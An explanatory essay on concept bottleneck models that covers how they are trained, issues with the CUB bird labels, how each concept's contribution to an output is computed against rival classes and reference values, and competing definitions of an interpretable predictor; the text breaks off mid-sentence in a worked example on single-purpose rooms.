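# Concept-level explanations and the need for an interpretable predictor

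## What a concept-based model is and what its explanation claims

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that first scores an input on concepts, meaning properties that people have names for, and then computes its output from those scores. Given a photograph of a room, such a model might produce 0.8 for "indoor" and 0.6 for "bright", and compute the label "living room" from these scores. An ordinary deep network computes the label from the pixels through a great many intermediate numbers that have no names. Concept-based models are attractive because whoever runs one can show the named scores to a user as the reason for the output.

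Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 such models, use the room as their running example. The part that turns the input $x$ into concept scores is the concept encoder, $g$, usually a deep network. It returns a vector $\hat{c} = g(x)$ with one number for each of $k$ concepts. The part that turns the scores into the output is the predictor, $f$, so that the whole model computes

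$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

If $f$ receives only the concept scores, the model is a concept bottleneck model, and the input can affect the output only through those $k$ numbers. The explanation starts at the scores and doesn't require the user to follow $g$. Designers usually keep $f$ simple, most often a weighted sum, so that a person can follow how the scores produce the output. More than 80% of the works in the survey deal only with images, but the input can also be text. For example, a model can score a restaurant review on "overpriced" and "amazing flavors" and then classify it as positive or negative.

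Concept-based models existed before they had that name. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training photographs. They described 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes such as shape and colour, learned to detect the attributes from other images, and identified a new animal by its description. *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) proposed that recognition systems should describe things as well as name them, so that they could report a "spotty dog", or call an unfamiliar animal "hairy and four-legged". End-to-end neural networks, which go straight from input to output, soon became more accurate than attribute models, and attributes remained in use mainly where there were very few training examples.

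Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave it its current name. They take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. They tested this on bird photographs and on 36,369 knee x-rays. For the x-rays, the output was a four-level arthritis grade, and the ten concepts were signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

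The method needs expensive concept labels for the training examples. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on arranging concepts in hierarchies, models trained on paired images and text removed that requirement. The most popular of them, CLIP, places pictures and phrases in one vector space, so the similarity between a photograph and the words "red wing" can serve as a concept score without anyone labelling a wing. The field has grown quickly since then; Knab and colleagues found two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

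### The CUB birds

Most published results on concept bottleneck models involve one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

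Few concept bottleneck models use those labels unchanged. A single non-expert labelled each photograph, and workers differed on, for example, whether a belly was "red" or "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", all of them got that label. The researchers then dropped any concept that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112. Nearly everyone has used this version since.

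The vote replaced image-level labels, which record what a worker marked in a particular photograph, with class-level labels, which record what is typical of the species and are the same for all its photographs. A crow with its wings hidden behind a branch is still labelled as having black wings, and a female whose plumage differs from the majority gets the majority's colours. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the two kinds of label agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Some of the disagreement is worker error, so a model that reports only what is visible in each image could still match more than 82% of the class-level labels. But a model can reach 100% concept accuracy on class-level labels without detecting the individual concepts, by recognising the species and looking up its list of concepts.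 High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the encoder detects the concepts. The knee x-rays do not have this problem, because two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

A smaller problem, which Caltech warns about on the dataset's page, is that CUB shares images with ImageNet, the large photo collection used to pretrain many vision networks. A pretrained encoder may therefore already have been trained on some of the test images. Koh and colleagues' bird encoder was pretrained on ImageNet.

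### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example is a triple of an input $x$, its true concept labels $c$ and its true output $y$. Let $L_Y$ measure the error in the output and $L_{C_j}$ the error in the $j$-th concept. Koh and colleagues compared three training procedures.

*Independent* training fits the two parts separately, and $f$ learns from the true concept labels:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big).$$

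*Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ actually produces:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big).$$

*Joint* training fits both at once, with a number $\lambda > 0$ that sets how much the concepts matter relative to the output:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

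As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the concept penalty vanishes and the model becomes an ordinary network. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for the knees and $\lambda = 0.01$ for the birds, aiming for the best output accuracy that kept concept accuracy high. The test errors were as follows, with the knee grade error measured as root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

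| Training | Knee grade error | Bird species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by six or seven points. Joint training recovered most of that loss because it lets the output error flow back into the encoder $g$, which can then adjust the concept scores to help identify the species. This makes the scores harder to interpret, since the adjustments may have little to do with the named concepts. Sequential training prevents this by fixing $g$ before $f$ is trained. Independent training prevents it too, and also keeps $f$ from adapting to the encoder's quirks. However, $f$ then learns from true concept labels and has to work with predicted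 ones.

Researchers have not settled on one training procedure. In Knab and colleagues' table of 108 works, 50 use joint training, 50 use sequential training and 18 use independent training. Some works use more than one, and four require no training.

### Hard scores, soft scores and interventions

A concept score can be hard (0 or 1) or soft (any value in a range). *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives the usual way to convert soft scores to hard ones. The encoder produces a probability for each concept, and a soft model passes these probabilities to $f$. A hard model first rounds them. If the concepts are independent, it applies a threshold to each probability. If they are mutually exclusive, it sets the most probable concept to 1 and the rest to 0.

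Of the 108 works in Knab and colleagues' table, 84 use only continuous (soft) scores, 11 use only discrete ones, eight use both, and five represent each concept by a probability distribution. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes the preference for soft scores to accuracy, which in soft models comes close to that of ordinary networks. But soft scores are harder to interpret. A 0.6 for "bright" may mean that the room is moderately bright, or that the encoder rates "bright" as slightly more likely than not. A score near zero may mean that there is good evidence the concept is absent, or that there is no evidence either way. Soft scores can also carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports leakage even without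 joint training.

In some models, such as Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, the scores that $f$ receives are logits, the unbounded numbers that a squashing function would turn into probabilities. When the researchers gave $f$ probabilities instead in a joint model, the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

An intervention replaces one or more predicted scores by other values and recomputes the output. Suppose, with weights made up for illustration, that a predictor computes

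$$s = 2 \cdot \text{indoor} + 1 \cdot \text{bright} - 3 \cdot \text{bed}$$

and answers "living room" when $s$ is positive and "bedroom" otherwise. The encoder gives 0.8 for "indoor", 0.6 for "bright" and, wrongly, 0.8 for "bed". Then $s = 1.6 + 0.6 - 2.4 = -0.2$, and the answer is "bedroom". A user who sees that there is no bed sets that score to 0. Now $s = 2.2$ and the answer changes to "living room", with no retraining. On the knee x-rays Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist who corrects scores in this way, and supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With logits there is no true value to copy in, so for the birds they used a stand-in: the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data for "present", the 5th for "absent".

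An intervention changes a number inside the model, so its result shows only how the model behaves. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can improve the predicted grade even though inducing swelling in a patient would not give them arthritis. But in a jointly trained knee model with $\lambda$ at only 0.01, replacing the scores with the true concept values made predictions slightly worse, because the scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

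These models compute their output directly from the concept scores, which also distinguishes them from concept vectors fitted to a finished network. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes how to obtain such a vector for, say, "stripes". One feeds the network pictures with and without stripes, records the activations of one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Shifting the activations slightly along this vector shows how sensitive the label "zebra" is to that direction. But the network never had to represent stripes as such, and it still computes its output from the whole layer. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers of this kind to an ordinary bird-classification network, the classifiers got about 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% for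 the bottleneck models. Even if a classifier fit well, it would still be unclear how to change only that concept in the network.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who displays the scores and tells a user "these concepts explain this output" is asserting four things:

- A person can follow $f$ from the scores to the output.
- $f$ receives the displayed scores and nothing else.
- Each score measures the concept it is named after, and nothing more.
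- The result is short enough to read.

Knab and colleagues say that a user of these models can see how the concepts contribute to the prediction "provided that f is interpretable". That condition guarantees the claim about following $f$, but not the other three. The living-room formula shows this, because it is a weighted sum of three terms that anyone can follow, and it stays just as easy to follow in each of the cases below.

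Some designers add a direct connection from the photograph to the output when they suspect that their concepts miss something. The explanation still shows three terms being added, but the answer now also depends on a fourth term that nobody sees. Other models have a less obvious extra route: they keep a vector, called a concept embedding, behind each displayed score and pass that vector to $f$. Using a linear step does not prevent a bypass. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a "linearity problem" that lets recent models bypass the concepts entirely, and its remedy is to insert a non-linear layer after the concept scores.

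Suppose instead that the connections are unchanged and the model is trained jointly with $\lambda$ close to zero. Nothing then ties the unit labelled "indoor" to whether the scene is indoors. The unit can learn whatever best separates living rooms from bedrooms, and the formula will still multiply its value by 2. Even without pressure to separate the classes, a unit can miss its concept, for example by responding to sofas because sofas and interiors appear together in the training photographs. In both cases the explanation shows the correct arithmetic but labels the unit's value with the wrong concept.

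A predictor can be simple in form but still long to read. Koh and colleagues' bird predictor is a single linear layer, in principle as easy to follow as a predictor can be, but it connects 112 concepts to 200 species and so has 22,400 weights. The score of one species for one photograph is a sum of 112 terms, and a reader would have to compare two such sums to see why the model scored one sparrow species above another.

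The knee model has the opposite problem. Its predictor $f$ receives only ten scores, few enough for a radiologist to read. But $f$ is a small three-layer neural network, so the radiologist still can't see how the scores combine into a grade. Koh and colleagues also tried a linear predictor. It was about as accurate, but interventions on it helped less, and they could not explain why.

Of the 108 works in Knab and colleagues' table, 70 use only a linear predictor, and one uses either a linear predictor or a small neural network. Another 16 use small neural networks, six use symbolic rules, three use networks that operate on graphs, three pass the concepts to a language model, and nine do something else. The table lists Koh and colleagues under "linear" even though their knee model has a nonlinear predictor, so the true share of linear predictors is probably a little lower. Roughly two-thirds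 of the works therefore use a predictor whose every step a person could check. The survey has no comparable count for the other three claims. Knab and colleagues found no standard protocol for measuring leakage or for testing whether a score rests on the right evidence, and they found few studies that showed the explanations to users.

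## Working out how much each concept contributed to one output

Knab and colleagues write that concept scores "themselves serve as explanations" when the predictor is interpretable. But the scores alone don't show how much each concept contributed, because that also depends on how the predictor uses them. A concept can score high and make no difference to the output, or score low and determine it. With a linear predictor, multiplying each concept's score by its weight gives its contribution. In a non-linear predictor, the effect of one concept can depend on the values of the others, so there is no equally simple way to separate their contributions.

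### Weight times score

A linear predictor computes one number for each class $y$, the class score:

$$s_y = b_y + \sum_j w_{yj}\, c_j.$$

Here $c_j$ is the score of concept $j$, $w_{yj}$ is the weight that connects it to class $y$, and $b_y$ is a constant. The contribution of concept $j$ to class $y$ is the product $w_{yj} c_j$. The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the class score.

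Suppose a model scores a photograph of a room on four concepts and chooses between two classes. The numbers are illustrative, and both constants are zero.

| Concept | Score | Weight, living room | Weight, bedroom | Contribution, living room | Contribution, bedroom | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| indoor | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| bright | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | +0.18 |
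| bed | 0.1 | −2.0 | 3.0 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| sofa | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.40 | 0.00 | +1.40 |
| Class score | | | | 2.40 | 1.32 | +1.08 |

The softmax function turns class scores into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so living room gets

$$\frac{e^{2.40}}{e^{2.40} + e^{1.32}} \approx 0.75.$$

The odds of living room against bedroom are $e^{1.08}$, or about 2.9 to 1. Because the differences add up in the exponent, each concept multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. "Sofa" multiplies them by 4.1, "bright" by 1.2 and "bed" by 0.61, while "indoor" does not change them.

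The same contribution can change a class's probability by different amounts, so these contributions can't be read as percentages. In this photograph, the sofa's 1.40 raises the probability of living room by 33 percentage points, from 42% to 75%. If the photograph's "bed" score were 1, the same 1.40 would raise it only from 0.8% to 3.2%. For this reason, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, recommend splitting up the class score instead of the probability. Their method, DeepLIFT, divides a neural network's output among its inputs.

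The same split works in much larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) expresses the score of each token (a word or piece of a word) a language model produces as a sum of terms for known concepts, terms for unknown concepts, and a remainder that no concept accounts for. A concept's contribution to a longer passage is the sum of its contributions to the tokens in it.

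However, the contributions can add up exactly even when the concepts have the wrong names. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that when the encoder's concept layer and the predictor are both linear, replacing the concepts with random strings hardly changes the accuracy. The contributions of the random strings would also add up exactly.

### Comparing the answer with a rival class

"Indoor" has the highest score in the example and makes the second-largest contribution to living room. It contributes the same amount to bedroom, so it has no effect on the choice between them. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, explains that if an input has the same weight for every class, its term appears in the numerator and in every part of the denominator of the softmax, and so cancels. The choice depends on the last column of the table, where "sofa" contributes 1.40 to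 a difference of 1.08 and "bed" takes 0.50 away.

A stronger reason to look at differences is that the model's predictions do not determine the contributions to a single class. In the example, adding 2 to the weight of "indoor" and subtracting 2 from the weight of "sofa" for both classes changes the weights for living room to 3.0, 0.5, −2.0 and 0.0, and those for bedroom to 3.0, 0.2, 3.0 and −2.0. "Indoor" now contributes 2.70 to living room and "sofa" contributes nothing. But the class scores, now 2.80 and 1.72, still differ by 1.08, so living room still has a probability of 75%.

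For any photograph, adding a vector $v$ to the weights of every class adds the same amount, $\sum_j v_j c_j$, to every class score, which does not change the softmax probabilities. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give identical probabilities but different contributions. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which selects one of these sets based on the size of its weights, not its predictions. The statement "sofa contributed 1.4 to living room" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, while "sofa contributed 1.4 to the difference between living room and bedroom" is true for all of these sets.

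Shrikumar and colleagues deal with this by subtracting, from each contribution, the average of that input's contributions to all classes. With two classes this gives half the difference, so "sofa" would get 0.70. With 200 bird species, the average includes many that nobody would confuse with the bird in the photograph, so a comparison with one specific rival class is usually more useful. Shrikumar and colleagues made such a comparison when they turned a handwritten 8 into a 3. They ranked the pixels by the difference between their contributions to the two digits and erased up to 157 of them, a fifth of the image. The second most probable class is a natural default for the comparison, though a user may want to ask about another.

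When there are more than two classes, a positive contribution to a class does not even guarantee that the concept makes that class more probable. *ECSEL* (2026) derives the condition for a different kind of equation-based classifier, and the same steps for a linear predictor give

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial c_j} = p_y \Big( w_{yj} - \sum_r p_r\, w_{rj} \Big),$$

where $p_r$ is the current probability of class $r$. Raising a concept's score makes class $y$ more probable only if its weight there is above the probability-weighted average of its weights for all classes. If the room model had a third class, "hotel lobby", with a weight of 3.0 on "sofa", and already considered it the most likely answer, a higher sofa score could make living room less probable despite the weight of 2.0.

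*REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) has a numerical example of scores and probabilities moving in opposite directions. Three classes have scores of 5, 3 and −2, and a change to one feature moves them to 2.5, 1.5 and −1. The second class loses half its score, yet its probability rises from 12% to 26%, because the leading class has lost more. (The paper prints 4.73% for the first figure, which fits a score of 2, not 3.)

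### Choosing a reference value

Multiplying a concept's weight by its score measures the concept's effect relative to a score of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that methods of this form implicitly use zero as the reference. They advise users to choose the reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used zeros for handwritten digits, where zero represents the empty background. They used the expected frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences.

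The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a contribution. In the comparison of living room with bedroom, the weight of "bed" is −2.0 − 3.0 = −5.0. Measured from 0, its score of 0.1 contributes −5.0 × 0.1 = −0.5, which counts against living room. If the average score for "bed" in the training photographs is 0.5, the same score measured from that average contributes −5.0 × (0.1 − 0.5) = +2.0, which counts strongly in favour. Both figures are correct, because the photograph shows slightly more sign of a bed than a photograph with none, but much less than the average training photograph.

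If $r_j$ is the reference value of concept $j$, the general formula for the comparison of class $y$ with a rival $y'$ is

$$s_y - s_{y'} = \underbrace{(b_y - b_{y'}) + \sum_j (w_{yj} - w_{y'j})\, r_j}_{\text{difference at the reference}} + \sum_j (w_{yj} - w_{y'j})(c_j - r_j).$$

Changing the reference moves amounts between the first part and the contributions, but the total stays at 1.08. With a reference of 0.5 for all four concepts, the first part is −1.35, so a photograph with average scores would get 21% for living room. "Bed" then makes the largest contribution, and the contribution of "sofa" falls from 1.40 to 0.40.

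Several published models measure a concept's contribution relative to its average score. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use the language model GPT-3 to generate the concepts and train the concept layer to match CLIP's similarity scores. They then standardize each concept's score, shifting and scaling it to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, and multiply the result by the weight. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) does the same and adds a constant for each class. When a standardized score is below zero, Oikarinen and colleagues put "NOT" before the concept's name. Their bird model recognised a red-headed woodpecker mainly by "a red head", but "NOT a rosy breast" also supported the prediction.

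These negative concepts can make up most of an explanation. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) shows the eight largest contributions to one correct identification of a rose-breasted grosbeak. Five are labeled "NOT", including the two largest, "NOT solid belly pattern" and "NOT solid breast pattern". The label can mislead because it means "less likely than on average", not "absent". For example, "NOT black bill color" is on the list even though the model gave a black bill a probability of 0.20.

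Zero makes sense as a reference if a score of zero means that the concept is absent and the user wants to know what its presence added. It makes less sense for other kinds of score. For example, some of the bird models that Koh and colleagues trained pass logits to the predictor, and a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of one half. Multiplying weight by logit therefore measures each concept's contribution relative to that probability rather than to the concept's absence. A user who wants to know why two photographs got different answers can use one photograph's scores as the reference for the other.

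### What a low score leaves open

The encoder could have given "bed" a score of 0.1 for several reasons. The photograph may show the whole room with no bed in it, or an object under a blanket that is probably not a bed. Or it may show only half the room and give no evidence either way, and the encoder may have learned to give a low score whenever it finds no bed. The predictor receives 0.1 in every case and computes the same contribution, which is +2.0 measured from the average. In the last case, the display would therefore present a lack of evidence as strong evidence for a living room. If the encoder had instead given the average score of 0.5 because it lacked evidence, living room would have received 28% and the answer would have been "bedroom".

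Hiding the evidence for a concept does lower its score in practice. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that, in a test on one bird model, blurring the body part a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the bird still had the part.

The score alone cannot distinguish these cases. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) computes the uncertainty of a single score $c$ between 0 and 1 as $c(1-c)$. This gives 0.09 for "bed" and also for "indoor", whose score is 0.9. The formula only measures how far the score is from 0 or 1, so it cannot show whether the encoder had any evidence for the score.

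A model needs a separate number to express its uncertainty about a concept. Probabilistic concept bottleneck models represent each concept by a distribution, whose spread can provide that number. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) reports that, in bird and animal photographs, this uncertainty rose when the relevant part of the picture was hard to see. But in the sample photographs shown in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, such a model often reported low uncertainty for concepts that were visually unclear. *ReCAP* (2026), a method that consults concepts one at a time, can mark a concept as present or absent, or it can abstain, which "makes no concept assertion". It runs the encoder several times with random units switched off and abstains if the outputs vary too much.

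### Correlated concepts

The contributions also depend on the weights, and correlated concepts can make the weights close to arbitrary. Suppose the room model had a fifth concept, "cushions", whose score always equalled that of "sofa". The living room weights for "sofa" and "cushions" could then be 2.0 and 0, 1.0 and 1.0, or 5.0 and −3.0, and the class scores would be the same for every photograph. But in the photograph above, "sofa" would contribute 1.40, 0.70 or 3.50, and in the last case the cushions would appear as evidence against a living room.

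Real concepts rarely match this perfectly, but strong correlation has a similar effect. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, study it in models that predict a number from a weighted sum. For feature $j$, let $R_j^2$ be the share of its variation that the other features can predict. The variance of its weight, over repeated samples of the output, is proportional to

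$$\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The second factor is the variance inflation factor. It is 10 if the other features predict 90% of the variation, and 100 if they predict 99%. Statisticians often treat values above 10 as a sign of severe correlation.

Sharma and colleagues tried this on a dataset of 21,263 superconducting materials, using 81 features to predict the temperature at which each material loses its electrical resistance. They refitted the model on 500 resampled datasets of 810 materials each, and the weights often varied by at least their average size. With twenty times as much data, the weights became stable, and the model predicted new materials about as well as those it was trained on. Yet some of the stable weights made no physical sense. The mean and geometric mean of the atomic mass carry almost the same information,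 and both correlate with the temperature in the same direction, but their weights had opposite signs. A feature with a variance inflation factor of around 10,000 had one of the largest weights.

The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. It stabilized the weights and removed most of the sign reversals. But the pattern of weights can change drastically with the strength of the penalty, even when accuracy hardly changes, so good predictions do not show which pattern to believe. These results are for regression. The exact formula does not apply to softmax classifiers, but the underlying problem does, because different weights can still produce nearly the same class scores.

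A concept can also receive a weight when it is unrelated to the class. Suppose the encoder's "sofa" score is too high in bright photographs, by 0.2 times the "bright" score, and living rooms are no brighter than bedrooms. A predictor with weights of 2.0 on "sofa" and −0.4 on "bright" removes the error exactly, but "bright" then counts against living room. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example, in which a model subtracts a sex-specific baseline from a disease marker, and concludes that linear models are not as easy to interpret as researchers widely assume. Changing the explanation method may not help, because *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that most of the methods it studies give such a feature some importance.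 The contribution of −0.4 × 0.6 correctly describes what the model computed, but it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about living rooms.

There is some evidence that concept models are more stable than this suggests. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) trained bottleneck models on 22 of the CUB concepts with different random seeds and compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, two models shared 4.45 of the five, compared with about 1.1 expected by chance. But the models were trained independently, meaning that both predictors learned from the same true concept labels, and only the seed differed. Sharma and colleagues changed the data, which is a harder test. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which looks for sets of different models that fit the same data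 almost equally well, also notes that added randomness often leads to similar solutions.

Computing each concept's variance inflation factor and refitting the predictor on resampled data can help detect the problem. If two concepts nearly always occur together, reporting their joint contribution is safer. "Sofa" and "cushions" together contribute 1.40 however the predictor divides the weight between them.

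### One output and the whole predictor

The weights describe how the predictor treats all inputs, while the contributions are specific to one input. In the comparison of living room with bedroom, "bed" has by far the largest weight in magnitude, −5.0 against 2.0 for "sofa", so a description of the whole predictor should put "bed" first. In this photograph, however, the "bed" score is so low that the contribution of "sofa", measured from zero, is almost three times the size of that of "bed".

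Oikarinen and colleagues draw the whole predictor as lines from concepts to classes, with the thickness of each line showing its weight. In their model of ImageNet, "citrus fruit" connects to both "orange" and "lemon", and colours separate the two. For a single photograph, they draw a bar chart of each concept's contribution. Confusingly, "NOT" marks a negative weight in the line diagram but a below-average score in the bar chart.

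The two views also call for different corrections. When their ImageNet model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet (a kind of hat), Oikarinen and colleagues changed the score of "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, which corrected that one output. In other cases the scores looked right but the weights were wrong, so they edited the weights. Five such edits changed ten of the model's 4.5 million weights and affected every photograph involving those concepts and classes. On the validation images, the edits corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong.

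### What would have changed the answer

A contribution explains the answer the model gave, but a user may also want to know how easily the answer could have been different. In the room example, "bed" contributes only −0.5 when measured from zero, but raising its score to 1 changes the class scores to 0.60 for living room and 4.02 for bedroom. The probability of living room then falls from 75% to about 3%. The answer changes once the "bed" score passes 0.32. Setting "bright" to 0 leaves living room at 71%, and no change to "indoor" has any effect.

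Such a change shifts the difference between two classes by the difference in their weights multiplied by the change in score, here −5.0 × 0.9 = −4.5. This shift does not depend on the reference value or on weights that all classes share, so "if the bed score had been 1, living room would have got 3%" avoids both of the choices that affect contributions. However, the statement does depend on the new value being meaningful. On a standardized scale, as in the hat example, a score of 0 represents the average training photograph, not the absence of a hat.

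The result also depends on what happens to the other concepts. The calculation left "sofa" at 0.7, but photographs with a bed may show sofas less often. Park points out that most concept bottleneck models never carry a correction over to related concepts. Park's model sorts images into groups with typical combinations of concepts. A correction updates the probability of each group, which in turn updates the other concepts' scores. On CUB, supplying the true values of five concepts raised the model's accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a hard model that changes only the corrected concepts, though CUB's class-level labels make the concepts unusually easy to infer from one another. A user should know whether the calculation behind a "what if" statement changed only one concept's score or also updated the scores of related concepts.

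### What a display should contain

For each concept, a user needs the score, the contribution, the class that the answer is being compared with, and the reference value. For the room, with averages of 0.5 as the reference, the display would look like this:

| Why living room (75%) and not bedroom (25%)? | Score | Average | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average photograph | | | −1.35 |
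| bed | 0.1 | 0.5 | +2.00 |
| sofa | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.40 |
| bright | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.03 |
| indoor | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | +1.08 |

The first row is needed for the contributions to add up to the total. The row for "bed" should read "below average", not "no bed", with a warning if the encoder had little evidence. A line underneath can add that living room would drop to 3% if the "bed" score were 1.

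## Choosing a predictor whose reasoning can be followed

A weighted sum lets a reader split each class score into one term per concept. About a third of concept-based models instead put something else between the concept scores and the output, such as a small network, a set of rules or a language model. Designers often call these predictors interpretable too. Researchers use the word for at least three standards, and a predictor can meet one but fail another. A person may be able to carry out the predictor's computation, understand each of its parts, or predict its answers.

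### Carrying out the computation and understanding its parts

Lipton (2016) named the first two in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Koh and colleagues' bird predictor, a single linear layer with 22,400 weights, is decomposable but not simulatable.

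Lipton concluded that no family of models is interpretable in itself. A weighted sum with enough terms, a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. How easy a tree is to follow also depends on whether the person wants to understand the whole tree or a single prediction. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 endpoints, too many to take in, but each input passes through only ten questions.

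Parts of a model that look meaningful can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight of vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight is easy to describe, but a reader can't interpret it without knowing the model's other inputs.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that designers should restrict the form of the model itself instead of building a second model to explain an opaque one. The right restriction depends on the field, and might be a small number of terms or a guarantee that a higher value of some input never lowers the predicted risk. Rudin also disputed the common belief that such restrictions reduce accuracy, since simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data are structured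 and the features are meaningful. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate.

Rudin's argument applies particularly well to the predictor of a concept-based model. The encoder usually has to be a deep network because pixels are not meaningful features. If the encoder works, the concept scores it produces are meaningful, so there is less reason to expect that predicting the output from them requires a complicated model.

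### Predicting the answers

In its remaining sense, "interpretable" means that a person can predict the model's answer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a definition. Its example is a model that takes pictures of the digits 0 and 1 in different colours and has two internal features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and an output, $Y$. A user translates $X_1$ as "one", $X_2$ as "red" and $Y$ as "even".

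For a zero that isn't red, the features are $(0, 0)$ and the model outputs $Y = 1$. The user can reach a conclusion in two ways. They can run the model and translate its output as "even", or they can translate the features as "not a one, not red" and reason from ordinary knowledge that the digit must be a zero and is therefore even. If both ways lead to the same conclusion for every input, the model is interpretable to that user. Barbiero and colleagues call this property *inference equivariance*.

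Under this definition, interpretability is relative to a user, because the second route depends on what that person knows. It is also a matter of degree, since the two routes may agree on some inputs and not on others. In most cases, nobody can check it by trying every input. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values, or about $10^{30}$. Replacing pixels with concepts helps if there are few concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can list instantly, but the 112 bird concepts have about $5 \times 10^{33}$, more than the small picture has.

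With that many combinations, a person can predict the predictor's answers only by knowing its general form, just as someone who knows that price is proportional to weight does not need a table of prices. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that predicting the outputs is "essential (but not enough)" and that the model must also have a structure the user can reason with. If the user can only reason about weighted sums, the predictor must be a weighted sum. On this view, a predictor that applies an arbitrary deep network to the concepts fails the requirement, however good the concepts are, because the network has no well-defined structure to reason with.

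### Exactly one of two concepts

A small test case shows what the different forms of predictor can and can't do. Suppose an estate agent wants to find photographs of single-purpose rooms, meaning rooms with a bed or a sofa but not both. The concept scores are hard, so there are four cases. The predictor should answer yes for a bed alone or a sofa alone, and no for neither or both.

A *linear layer* answers yes when

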